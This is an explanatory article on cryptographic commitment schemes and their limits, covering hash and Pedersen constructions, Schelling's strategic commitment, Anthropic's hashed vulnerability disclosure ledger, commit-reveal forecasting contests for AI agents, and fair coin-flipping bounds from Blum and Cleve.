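# Cryptographic commitment schemes for AI agents' promises and sealed offers

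## What a commitment scheme does, and the other meaning of "commitment"

A cryptographic commitment scheme is a protocol that lets one party fix a message now, keep it secret, and prove later what it was. Cryptographers use these schemes for coin flips between people who cannot see the same coin, for sealed-bid auctions, for voting systems and as parts of larger proofs. AI agents (programs that negotiate, bid and buy for a person or a firm) have the same need. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent must each name a price, and the sale goes through at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Whichever agent answers second can see the other's price and adjust its own to get a better deal. A commitment scheme removes that advantage without a trusted go-between.

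A commitment scheme is usually compared to a sealed envelope. In the commit phase, the sender seals a message in an envelope and gives it to the receiver, who cannot read it yet. In the reveal phase, the sender opens the envelope in front of the receiver. The two agents above would exchange envelopes and open them only once both had arrived, a procedure called commit-reveal. The digital envelope is a short string, the commitment, which the sender computes from the message and a random value, the nonce. To open it, the sender discloses the message and the nonce, and the receiver repeats the computation and checks that the result matches the commitment.

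Economists use "commitment" differently. To them, a negotiator has committed to a price after making it impossible to accept any other, or ensuring that they would lose too much by doing so. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a promise appears to involve both, and the confusion matters when the question is whether binding a message also binds the agent that sent it.

### Hiding and binding

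An envelope fails if the receiver peeks or the sender swaps the contents. Cryptographers model each failure as a game and ask how often a cheater could win. *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023), notes for a Stanford course, gives the games in their standard form.

In the hiding game, the cheater is the receiver. It picks any two messages, say a price of 40 and a price of 60. A referee flips a fair coin to choose one, commits to it with a fresh nonce and hands over the commitment, and the receiver guesses which message is inside. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the scheme is hiding if no efficient receiver beats one half by more than a negligible margin. "Negligible" means that the margin shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the security parameter λ (roughly, the length in bits of the random values) grows. Because the receiver chooses the messages,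 the commitment must give no useful help even to a receiver that has already narrowed the price down to two candidates.

In the binding game, the sender is the cheater. It wins if it produces one commitment and two openings that contain different messages and both pass the receiver's check. It doesn't have to follow the scheme when computing the commitment. The scheme is binding if every efficient sender has only a negligible probability of winning.

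A sender that never opens its commitment does not break either property. Neither game tests whether the message is true or whether the sender will do what the message describes.

### A hash and a nonce

The construction that needs the least computation uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-3, which turns an input of any length into a short string. Nobody knows a practical method of finding two inputs with the same output. The sender draws a random nonce r and publishes c = H(m, r), the hash of the message m and the nonce together. Without the nonce, the scheme would be useless for most messages between agents, because the receiver could hash every plausible message and look for a match. If the message is a whole-number price from 1 to 1,000, that takes at most 1,000 hashes. With a 256-bit nonce, the receiver would have to test each price with up to 2^256 nonces, which is infeasible.

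The software must also encode the message and nonce unambiguously. If it joins them end to end and the nonce can be any length, then message "12" with nonce "345" and message "123" with nonce "45" both become "12345" and have the same hash. The sender can then open the commitment as either message without attacking the hash function. Requiring a fixed-length nonce prevents this.

Even if nobody can find collisions in the hash function, the construction may not hide the message. *Commitment Schemes*, an online chapter, points out that a hash function could have that property and still reveal the first bit of its input. Proofs therefore use the random oracle model, which treats H as a random function that everybody, cheaters included, can only query. In that model, Rotem derives bounds for a λ-bit nonce, a λ-bit output and a cheater who makes q queries. The receiver learns nothing until it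 queries the right nonce, so it wins the hiding game with probability at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q). To break binding, the sender needs two inputs that collide, and since q queries contain on the order of q² pairs, its chance is at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. For λ = 256 and 2^80 queries (about 10^24), the receiver's edge is roughly 2^−176 and the sender's chance is roughly 2^−96. Binding is weaker than hiding here, so a designer who wants both to be equally secure makes the output about twice as long as the nonce.

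These bounds hold for an idealised function, and replacing it with SHA-3 is a heuristic step. Rotem acknowledges that some contrived schemes are secure in the idealised model but insecure with every real hash function, although he knew of no such attack on a natural scheme.

### Pedersen's scheme in small numbers

The other classic construction is algebraic. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) uses a group of prime order q with two elements g and h, chosen so that nobody knows the exponent x for which g^x = h. That exponent is the discrete logarithm of h, and in a well-chosen large group no ordinary computer can find it in reasonable time. To commit to a number m between 0 and q − 1, the sender picks a random r in the same range and publishes g^m · h^r. The opening is the pair (m, r).

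A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat, so they form a group of order 11. Let g = 2 and h = 3. A sender with message 5 and nonce r = 4 computes 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9, and 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12. The product 9 · 12 = 108 leaves 16, and the sender publishes 16.

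Now consider a receiver with unlimited computing power who lists every opening that yields 16:

| Message m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce r | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

For each message, exactly one nonce produces 16. Because the sender drew the nonce uniformly, 16 is equally likely whatever the message was, so the receiver learns nothing new from the full list. This property is called perfect hiding, and it holds however much computing power the receiver has.

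A dishonest sender, however, could use the same list to change its message. It could open 16 as message 7 with r = 1, since 2^7 = 128 leaves 13 on division by 23, and 13 · 3 = 39 leaves 16. To find that entry, it needs the exponent that links h to g. Here 2^8 = 256 leaves 3, so 3 = 2^8, and every commitment g^m · h^r equals 2^(m + 8r). Since 16 = 2^4, any pair for which m + 8r leaves 4 on division by 11 will open it. The honest opening gives 5 + 32 = 37 and the false one gives 7 + 8 = 15, both of which leave 4.

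Pedersen proves the converse, that a sender who can cheat can also find the discrete logarithm, and this makes the scheme usable. Anyone who holds two different openings (m, r) and (m′, r′) of one commitment can compute the exponent as (m − m′)/(r′ − r) modulo q. In the toy case that is (5 − 7)/(1 − 4), or 2/3, which equals 8 modulo 11 because 3 · 8 = 24 leaves a remainder of 2. Anyone can find the 8 by trial in a group of eleven elements. Binding depends on using a much larger group, with some 2^256 elements, where nobody knows a feasible way to find the exponent on existing machines.

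It follows that the sender must not choose h. If it picks a secret x and announces h = g^x, it can open every later commitment to whatever it pleases. Pedersen leaves the choice to a trusted centre or to the participants acting jointly. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, let each receiver supply its own h, which is safe because a receiver who knows the exponent still faces the full list above. A further option in *Commitment Schemes* is to derive h by hashing a public string whose choice leaves no room for manoeuvre. The chapter also cites the Scytl/SwissPost electronic voting system as a real case in which someone could have exploited the trapdoor, so the worry is not purely a classroom one. (The algebra has another cost, malleability: an outsider can turn a Pedersen commitment into a commitment to a related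 message without knowing the original.)

### Why one side always rests on an assumption

Pedersen's scheme hides perfectly but binds only as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute. No two-party scheme in which the sender and receiver exchange messages without outside help can both hide and bind unconditionally. If a scheme is perfectly binding, each commitment can be opened to at most one message. A receiver with unlimited time can then try every message with every nonce until a pair reproduces the commitment. The message in that pair must be the true one, so the scheme does not hide unconditionally. If a scheme is perfectly hiding, the commitment could have come from any message, so it has an opening to every message. A sender with unlimited time can find a second opening, so the scheme does not bind unconditionally. This argument does not depend on how the scheme works internally,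 and it extends to schemes with several rounds if the whole transcript takes the place of the single string. Rotem notes that the combination remains impossible even if "perfect" is relaxed to "all but a negligible chance".

A designer therefore chooses which side to leave exposed. The ElGamal commitment, a close relative of Pedersen's scheme, makes the opposite choice. Its sender publishes the pair (g^r, g^m · h^r), which in the toy group is (16, 16) for message 5 and nonce 4. Only nonce 4 produces the first entry, and with that nonce only message 5 produces the second. The false opening with r = 1 fails because it would require a first entry of 2. But a receiver who can compute discrete logarithms can find the nonce from the first entry and then recover the message.

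The choice between perfect hiding and perfect binding depends partly on how long each property must last. Binding has to hold only until the receiver has checked the opening, but hiding may have to hold for decades, since the receiver can store the string and wait for more powerful computers. Perfect hiding therefore looks like the better choice for a secret the sender may never want to disclose. Unconditional hiding also doesn't depend on Pedersen's algebra. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) constructed schemes from any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*. These schemes hide the secret even from receivers with unlimited computing power, up to a negligible error.

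Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm computes discrete logarithms quickly on a sufficiently large quantum computer. A sender with such a computer could open Pedersen commitments to any message, although the messages in old, unopened commitments would stay permanently secret. If the commitments used ElGamal instead, a receiver with such a computer could read every one it had ever stored, but no sender could open one to a different message.

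As far as anyone knows, quantum computers would weaken hash commitments but not break them. Grover's quantum search finds an unknown 256-bit nonce in about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. For collisions in a 256-bit hash, quantum methods cut the number of evaluations from about 2^128 to about 2^85, but they require an enormous memory. Longer nonces and outputs restore the lost security. The bounds quoted earlier count only classical queries, so a designer who expects quantum adversaries needs a new analysis, not just larger numbers in the old formula.

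### Encryption and signatures do different jobs

Encryption also hides a message, and Kamm (2007), in *Duality Between Encryption and Commitments*, stresses how similar the two structures are. The difference she identifies is that encryption has an additional secret key. Encryption is meant to let whoever holds that key read the message without the sender's cooperation. A plain hash or Pedersen commitment has no such key, so the receiver normally has to wait for the sender to open it. The formula for an ElGamal commitment, however, closely resembles ElGamal encryption with h as the public key. A receiver who knows that 3 = 2^8 can read the message in the pair (16, 16) by dividing the second entry by the eighth power of the first, which removes the nonce and leaves 9, or 2^5. In Pedersen's scheme, knowing the same exponent lets a sender change the message.

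Encryption does not necessarily bind the sender to a message, either. The one-time pad keeps a message perfectly secret by adding a random key to it bit by bit. But a sender later asked to reveal the key can compute a false one that decrypts the ciphertext to any other message of the same length.

A digital signature establishes a message's origin and integrity but, unlike a commitment, does not hide the message. The signer uses a private key to compute a string from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The message is normally sent unencrypted with the signature. If the signer withholds it, an observer can still test likely messages against the signature, just as with a hash that lacks a nonce. The signer can also sign a contradictory message a minute later. A commitment alone does not show who made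 it, and nothing in the string 16 identifies its sender. Agents that need to know both what was committed and who committed to it will usually sign the commitment.

### Schelling's commitment

None of these tools constrains what the sender does next. An older idea, which the economist Thomas Schelling worked out for bargaining, addresses that. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) studies tactics that consist in a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". An agent makes a strategic commitment in this sense when it changes its own options or payoffs so that a stated future action becomes its best or only one.

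In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" achieves little, because both sides know that the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then at $19,000 he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can see that he will refuse, and so must choose between $16,000 and no sale. An agent with limited authority gets the same result. If a board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, its representative cannot offer more.

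For the bet to work, the seller must be able to see it, since otherwise the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The bet must also be hard to undo. Schelling observes that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum for the buyer's release, which would return the bargaining to where it began.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) shows the mechanism in a payoff table, without the real estate example. Column chooses between I and II, then Row sees the choice and chooses between i and ii.

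| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Row plays ii | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

Column reasons backwards from Row's best replies. After I, Row does best with i, and Column gets 5. After II, Row does best with ii, and Column gets 2. So Column plays I, and Row gets 2. Now suppose Row, before Column moves, visibly attaches a penalty of 5 to its own choice of i. Row's payoffs in the upper line drop to −3 and −4, so ii becomes its better choice whatever Column does. Column would now get 1 from I and 2 from II, so it switches to II. Row gets 5 and never incurs the penalty. Row has gained by making some of its own outcomes worse, which in effect lets it move before Column.

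Any penalty above 2 works in this table, but a penalty of 1 is too small. Row would still prefer i after I (a payoff of 1 against 0), so Column, knowing this, would play I, and Row would lose one unit without gaining anything. Schelling's threats are the conditional version of this device, in which a player commits to a reply instead of a first move.

Suppose Row instead uses a hash to publish a commitment to the message "I will play ii". Column cannot read the message until Row opens it, and if Row opens it at once, Column learns only that Row wrote it beforehand. The scheme works as intended, because Row cannot pretend to have written something else, but it leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. After Column plays I, Row is still free to play i and earn 2 rather than play ii and earn 0.

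Suppose next that a referee will play for Row whatever the envelope contains. Row's action is now irrevocable, but Column cannot respond to it while the envelope is shut. On these payoffs, Column does better with I unless it puts the chance of ii above five in six, so if Row has sealed ii, it may well get 0. To benefit from being bound, Row has to show its choice before Column moves, which gives up the secrecy the scheme was built to provide. A cryptographic commitment fixes a message and hides it until the sender opens it, whereas a strategic commitment fixes an action and changes the other side's reply only if the other side can see it.

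## Anthropic's published hashes of undisclosed software flaws

Anyone who finds a security flaw in widely used software has good reason to keep the details secret until its maintainers fix it, because attackers could use them. The finder may also want to prove later that it already knew of the flaw. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in this position on 7 April 2026, when it announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99 percent of the flaws still had no patch. They published hashes instead of details for some of those unpatched flaws.

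Anthropic published fifteen hashes, all computed with SHA-3-224, which has a 224-bit output. Seven are hashes of written reports, and eight are of proofs of concept, which demonstrate an attack. The flaws affect web browsers, the Linux kernel, cryptography libraries and a phone's lock screen, among other targets. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement from the same day, instead promised the specifics "after a fix is in place", so only the first promise requires disclosure of a flaw that is never fixed.

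Readers cannot work out the deadlines because the post does not give the dates of the reports. If Anthropic had reported every flaw behind the hashes by 7 April, the last deadline would have been 20 August. The post still displayed all fifteen hashes on 17 July, but Anthropic may have opened some of them by then, since a displayed hash can carry a link.

### The disclosure ledger

On 22 May Anthropic launched a public dashboard that includes the disclosure ledger, a much longer list of hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a structured text file about one finding. The file gives the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and any severity ratings known at the time. It also contains a SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept, so publishing the file commits Anthropic to a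 specific exploit without revealing it.

At first an entry shows only its hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. Anthropic opens the entry by publishing the file when the disclosure window closes.

| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
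| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes. Its headline describes 5,087 flaws as "disclosed", which here means that maintainers have received a private report. The dashboard gives no total for opened entries. About three weeks after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 27 fixed findings on display (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The public advisories listed in November name just under 100 distinct findings, or a little over 1 percent of the ledger. The number of openings may be higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

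### What a reader can check

Before an opening, a reader can confirm that a string is in the ledger and compare the ledger with older copies to see whether anything has disappeared. The reader cannot tell whether the string is a hash, since 512 random bits would look the same. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". An empty file is one of the few cases a reader can rule out, because its SHA-3-224 hash is a known constant beginning 6b4e0342, which matches none of the fifteen. The reader could not detect a file of gibberish.

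Establishing when Anthropic committed to a hash requires a copy held by someone else, because the ledger's "Date committed" column comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. In May, Anthropic described the hashes as a way to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date", but the November page omits that claim. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's total of 1,596 flaws in 281 projects in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public mailing list on 23 May. The message is independent evidence for the total, but not for any single hash. Each snapshot of the dashboard also carries a checksum of the data behind it, so anyone who saved an old checksum can detect later changes to that data.

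After an opening, a reader can download the file, compute its SHA-3-512 hash and compare the result with the ledger. A match shows that this exact text existed by the time an outsider first recorded the hash. Someone still has to run the reproduction steps on the named version of the code to learn whether the text is true.

A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is important either. The sealed severity ratings are opinions, and Claude tends to rate too high at the top of the scale. On the November dashboard, outside firms had reviewed 302 findings that Claude rated critical and agreed with that rating for 170 of them, or 56 percent, compared with 88 percent agreement across all severities. The hash is still useful because if a firm later revises a sealed rating, Anthropic has to show the new value beside the old one or the file will no longer match.

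A hash also does not establish that the committer found the flaw first or independently. Garrity noticed several entries for which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and he pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlaps may be innocent, but a person who copied someone else's report and hashed it would produce an equally valid commitment. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it is not a full record of what the models produced.

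### Guessing a message that has no nonce

Anthropic lists the fields in each hashed file, and none of them is a nonce. The April post likewise describes hashing the documents themselves. This method relies on preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to its input, but this protects a text only if nobody can guess it.

Suppose Anthropic had hashed only the project, the type of bug and the severity. The dashboard's 680 projects, about 20 types of bug and 4 severity levels would give 54,400 possible messages. An attacker whose computer tries a million hashes per second could test them all in about a twentieth of a second. Adding a line number between 1 and 10,000 would raise the count to 544 million, which would take nine minutes to test, and the attacker would know where to look for an unpatched flaw. Including a nonce in the hashed message would prevent this.

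The hashed files contain long descriptions, and even a researcher who had found the same flaw could not reproduce Anthropic's wording exactly. The unpredictable wording therefore provides much of the protection that a nonce would. If a file leaks, however, anyone who obtains the text can immediately confirm that it matches the published hash, which a separately stored nonce would prevent.

Binding against a dishonest committer depends on collisions being hard to find, which preimage resistance alone does not guarantee. A generic collision search on a 224-bit hash takes about 2^112 attempts, which is still far beyond available computing power.

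### Sealing every answer and opening one

A nonce does not stop a committer from sealing several contradictory messages. Ten yes-or-no forecasts have 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. A fraudulent forecaster can hash every set with its own nonce, publish all 1,024 hashes, wait for the events and open only the set that turned out right. Someone shown only that opening sees ten correct forecasts out of ten, which a person guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving. With SHA-3-512, the hashes take up 64 kilobytes in total. Each commitment is still binding, because its hash opens to only one set.

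The nonces even help the forecaster by making the strings look unrelated. Without them, an observer could compute all 1,024 hashes and find every one on the list.

A public, numbered ledger limits the trick because it shows how many commitments the forecaster made. A reader would see one opened entry and 1,023 sealed ones. Anthropic keeps such a ledger and says that it never removes a hash, and that an entry withdrawn before opening stays on the list, struck through. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates of one another, and it marked the duplicates in the ledger instead of deleting them.

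Readers still learn little about entries that are never opened. An entry withdrawn early shows only its hash and date, so readers can't tell whether it was a false alarm, a duplicate, or an edited file that received a new hash. Garrity linked an advisory for the publishing software Ghost to finding ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, but the November page links the same advisory to ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. The rules for duplicates and edits may well explain the change, but it shows that one flaw can have more than one entry. A ledger also doesn't protect against commitments that the same party publishes elsewhere under another name.

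### Forecasting agents in Foresight Arena

Selective opening gives the greatest advantage in forecasting, and *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a commit-reveal contest for AI agents designed to prevent it. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet money on events. An agent gives each question a probability. Before a deadline, it submits a hash of the round number, the list of probabilities and a 32-byte nonce to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. After the deadline, the agent reveals the list and the nonce, and the contract checks them against the hash. The contract scores the forecasts once the events have resolved.

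The nonce is necessary because sensible forecasts cluster around the market price. Without it, a rival who assumed that every probability was a whole percentage within five points of the market would have to try only 11^7 (about 19.5 million) lists.

The service that submits transactions for the agents accepts only one commitment per agent per round, to limit multiple entries. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say this rule provides resistance to fake identities, but any blockchain address can register as an agent. A developer could register 1,024 addresses and advertise the one with the best record. To prevent this, the limit would need to apply to each owner.

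The protocol specifies no penalty for an agent that does not reveal its forecasts. If news between the two deadlines makes them look bad, the agent can stay silent and avoid a score for that round. A careful buyer could count the missing reveals, which remain visible on the blockchain, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov go too far when they say that nobody can selectively report the record. They mention deposits only as a future extension. Auction designers use forfeited deposits to penalise bidders who refuse to open their sealed bids.

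The contest measures error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the market gives an event a 60 percent chance, an agent gives it 80 percent, and the event happens, the market's error is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent has an edge of 0.12.

The published results so far come entirely from a simulation, although the paper's introduction describes them as live. The tables use real models' names as placeholders. Over 50 simulated rounds, the best agent's average edge was 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, too small to distinguish from luck. Detecting a true edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts by the paper's calculation, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. A perfect score on ten questions would therefore be weak evidence of skill, even if the agent had sealed only one set of answers.

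### Who enforces the promise to publish

Anthropic's ledger has no penalty for failing to open the entries either. The company's promise to do so rests on *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), a set of operating principles that it wrote and can revise.

Garrity argued that the policy leaves the deadline unclear. In one passage, Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, but in another it says it will generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The policy also allows a 14-day extension and further changes in extenuating circumstances. By his count, ten unopened findings had already passed 90 days and another 168 would reach that point within a month. He also found it odd that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April.

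Some of these objections are now weaker. The FreeBSD flaw is on the November list, and many more findings have been opened than the 27 he saw. The ten late findings may not have been overdue under the April post, which allowed 135 days (90 plus 45). But by 4 October that period had also ended for every flaw reported by 22 May, 1,596 by Anthropic's count. The advisories listed in November cover fewer than 100 findings in total. Openings without an advisory, duplicates and extensions could explain much of the gap, so the figures do not prove that Anthropic broke its promise. The dashboard does not give a count of overdue entries, which would settle the matter.

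If Anthropic never published one of the files, the maintainers could still describe the flaw, but without the exact file they could not show which hash belonged to it. The hash prevents Anthropic from substituting a different text, but does not force it to publish anything. The company's public promise discourages silence by putting its reputation at stake, which works as a mild penalty in Schelling's sense. The ledger strengthens that penalty a little because critics can count the entries that remain sealed.

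## Blum's coin flip by telephone and the player who hangs up

Refusing to open a commitment does more damage when two sides are playing for a stake. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) imagines Alice and Bob, a newly divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car. If Bob calls heads over the phone and Alice tosses the coin, he has only her word for how it landed. In Blum's protocol, Alice instead commits to a secret number, and Bob gets the car if he correctly guesses a certain property of it.

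### The protocol with small numbers

The property is the Jacobi symbol, which is +1 or −1 for every number Alice may choose. For a prime such as 7, a number's symbol is +1 if it leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by 7, and −1 if it doesn't. Squares that are not multiples of the prime leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 when divided by 11. The symbol for 77 is the product of the symbols for 7 and 11. The number 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 11. Neither is the remainder of a square, so the symbol of 10 for 77 is (−1) · (−1) = +1.

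The coin flip has four steps:

1. Bob secretly picks two primes that each leave 3 on division by 4, here 7 and 11, and sends Alice their product, n = 77.
2. Alice picks a random number that shares no factor with 77, here 10. She squares it, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 23.
3. Bob guesses that the symbol of her number is +1.
4. Alice reveals 10. Bob checks that 10² leaves 23, computes the symbol and finds that he guessed right. He gets the car.

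Alice must also be able to find the symbol without knowing the primes. Blum lists rules for this that are about as fast for a computer as finding a greatest common divisor. For 10, she multiplies the symbols of 2 and 5. The symbol of 2 is −1 because 77 divided by 8 leaves a remainder of 5. A swapping rule lets her replace the symbol of 5 for 77 with the symbol of 77 for 5, which is also −1, so the product is +1.

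The number 23 is a commitment to the symbol, and 10 is its opening. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Of these, 10 and 67 have the symbol +1, and 32 and 45 have −1. Bob knows the primes and can find all four, but Alice was equally likely to pick any of them, so his guess at the symbol is right half the time, however powerful his computer is.

After Bob's correct guess, Alice would like to claim that she had picked 32 or 45. She can easily find 67, which is 77 − 10, but it has the same symbol as 10. Suppose she knew 45. Since 45² and 10² leave the same remainder, their difference, (45 − 10) · (45 + 10) = 35 · 55, is a multiple of 77. Neither 35 nor 55 is a multiple of 77, so each is divisible by one of the two primes. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, which lets Alice factor n. If Alice can cheat, she can therefore factor Bob's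 number, so the commitment is binding as long as factoring is hard. Blum used 80-digit primes and assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor their product in five years. Researchers factored a 160-digit number of this kind in 2003, so the protocol needs larger primes today.

Bob can cheat too, by choosing a bad n. If he sends 65, the product of 5 and 13, all four square roots of any square have the same symbol. He can then compute the symbol from the square and win every time. To prevent this, Blum has Bob send 80 squares. For each one, Alice randomly demands +1 or −1, and Bob must produce a square root with that symbol. With a bad n he can meet only one of the two demands for each square, so he passes the test with probability 1/2^80.

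### Simultaneous moves, and a refusal to open

The same steps work for any game in which both players should move at the same time. In rock-paper-scissors, Alice can commit to "rock", Bob can announce "paper" openly, and Alice then opens her commitment. Both players can also use commit-reveal, as the two agents do when naming prices.

But one player always learns the result first. If Bob announces "paper" while Alice's "rock" is still sealed, she knows that she has lost and can hang up. If both players commit, whoever opens second has this option. How much a player gains from this tactic, called a selective abort, depends on what happens after a broken round. Suppose the players blame a bad connection and replay the round, as they would a tie. If Alice opens only when she has won or tied, each round gives her a one-in-three chance of winning and no chance of losing, so she is certain to win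 eventually. If a broken round merely cancels a one-dollar bet, she gains an average of 33 cents per round in a game that should be even.

If Alice hangs up during the coin flip for the car, Bob might toss a coin himself to decide who gets it. Alice can then hang up whenever she has lost the first flip, which gives her a second chance half the time and raises her probability of winning from 1/2 to 3/4.

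A simple remedy is a rule that whoever stops loses. Alice then has no reason to hang up, since Bob gets the car anyway. But under this rule a player whose line fails also loses, and if Bob can cut the line after his guess, he can win by doing so. The rule doesn't help when nobody knows which result the quitter wanted, for example when computers in a network flip coins to choose a leader.

Blum foresaw that Alice might stop because she disliked the result, so he provided for a judge to settle the dispute. Both players sign their messages, so each holds proof of what the other sent. Under the "judge's protocol", the judge first demands all the signed messages. If neither player can show that the other took part in the flip, the judge declares the flip over. Otherwise the judge makes them complete it, checks Alice's number against the square she sent, and gives both a dated record of the result.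 Blum wanted these rules to be precise enough for a computer to act as the judge.

Once Alice has signed and sent her square, Bob can stay silent, later claim that he sent a guess, and have the court force her to continue. To avoid this risk, Blum advises her to get a letter from the judge ending the protocol. Blum also bars lawsuits more than five years after Bob first published n, partly because the primes may not stay secret that long. If Alice learned them, she could find 45 and fool the judge.

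Alice can't change her answer because of the number 23, and the court keeps her from withholding it. The court can do this only if it knows who she is and has some power over her. It would not know the identity of a program that trades under a new name every day, and would have no power over it.

### Cleve's limit

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that no exchange of messages can make the court unnecessary if the flip has to be almost perfectly fair. In each round of Cleve's model, Alice sends a message and then Bob sends one. An honest player must finish with a bit, 0 or 1, even if the other player quits. The bias of that bit is how far its probability of being 0 is from 1/2. If a protocol has r rounds and two honest players end with the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε, then one player can bias the other's bit by at least ε/(4r + 1).

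The proof considers each player's fallback bit, the bit it would output at a given point if it received nothing more. The players compute their first fallback bits before any message arrives, so these two bits are independent. Their last fallback bits are their final results, which agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. The probability of agreement must therefore rise at some point, and the player whose message causes the rise can exploit it.

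Take a point where Alice is about to send a message. Call her fallback bit a, Bob's current one b, and the one he will have after her message b′. To push Bob towards 0, she sends the message if a is 0 and quits before sending it if a is 1. She does the reverse to push him towards 1. The biases of these two strategies add up to

Pr[a = b′] − Pr[a = b],

which is exactly the rise in agreement that her message causes. Bob has a matching pair of strategies for each message he sends. With 2r messages, there are 4r strategies. When Cleve adds their biases, everything in the middle cancels, leaving the final agreement minus the initial agreement. The initial agreement can exceed one half only if Bob's first fallback bit is itself biased, and Alice can exploit that by quitting at the very start. With this extra strategy, the 4r + 1 biases add up to at least ε, so at least one of them must be as large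 as the average, ε/(4r + 1).

If honest players always agree, ε is 1/2, and the bound for ten rounds is (1/2)/41 = 1/82. This means one player can, by quitting early, raise the chance of one outcome from 50 to at least 51.2 percent. Keeping the bias below a tenth of a percentage point takes at least 125 rounds. Stronger cryptography does not lower the bound, because the cheater only runs the honest program and decides when to stop.

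The bias that the theorem guarantees need not favour the player who quits. Under the rule that whoever stops loses, Alice can give Bob the car every time by hanging up. This large bias harms only her, so the rule is compatible with the theorem and still works for deciding who gets the car whenever the connection is reliable.

Cleve extended the result to any group in which half the members may be faulty. If more than half are honest, known protocols can make the bias negligible. The option of stopping early also causes problems in asset exchanges and in the Ethereum blockchain, which builds random numbers from values that its participants reveal in turn.

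### Making it harder to know when to quit

Cleve also described a protocol that reduces the quitter's advantage by flipping many coins and taking the majority. Bob first sends r encrypted random bits. In each round Alice sends a random bit, and Bob then releases the key to his next bit. The coin is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. If Bob withholds a key, Alice replaces that bit and all his remaining ones with random bits. He can therefore suppress only one coin he has already seen, and one coin decides the majority only if the others are tied.

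With 101 coins, the first 100 are tied about 8 percent of the time. If Bob quits only when they are tied and the last coin goes against him, he quits in 4 percent of games. The replacement coin favours him in half of those, so he wins about 52 percent of the time. His advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, and a cleverer choice of when to quit changes only the constant factor. Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair Coin Flipping* that the corresponding protocol for t players, any number of whom may cheat, has a bias of order t/√r.

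Cleve left open the gap between 1/√r and his lower bound of order 1/r. More than twenty years later, Moran, Naor and Segev closed it in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (2009) with a protocol that hides from both players when quitting would help. A preliminary computation picks a secret round at random. In each round before that one, Alice and Bob receive new, independent random bits. From the secret round on, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one player quits, the other outputs the last bit it received.

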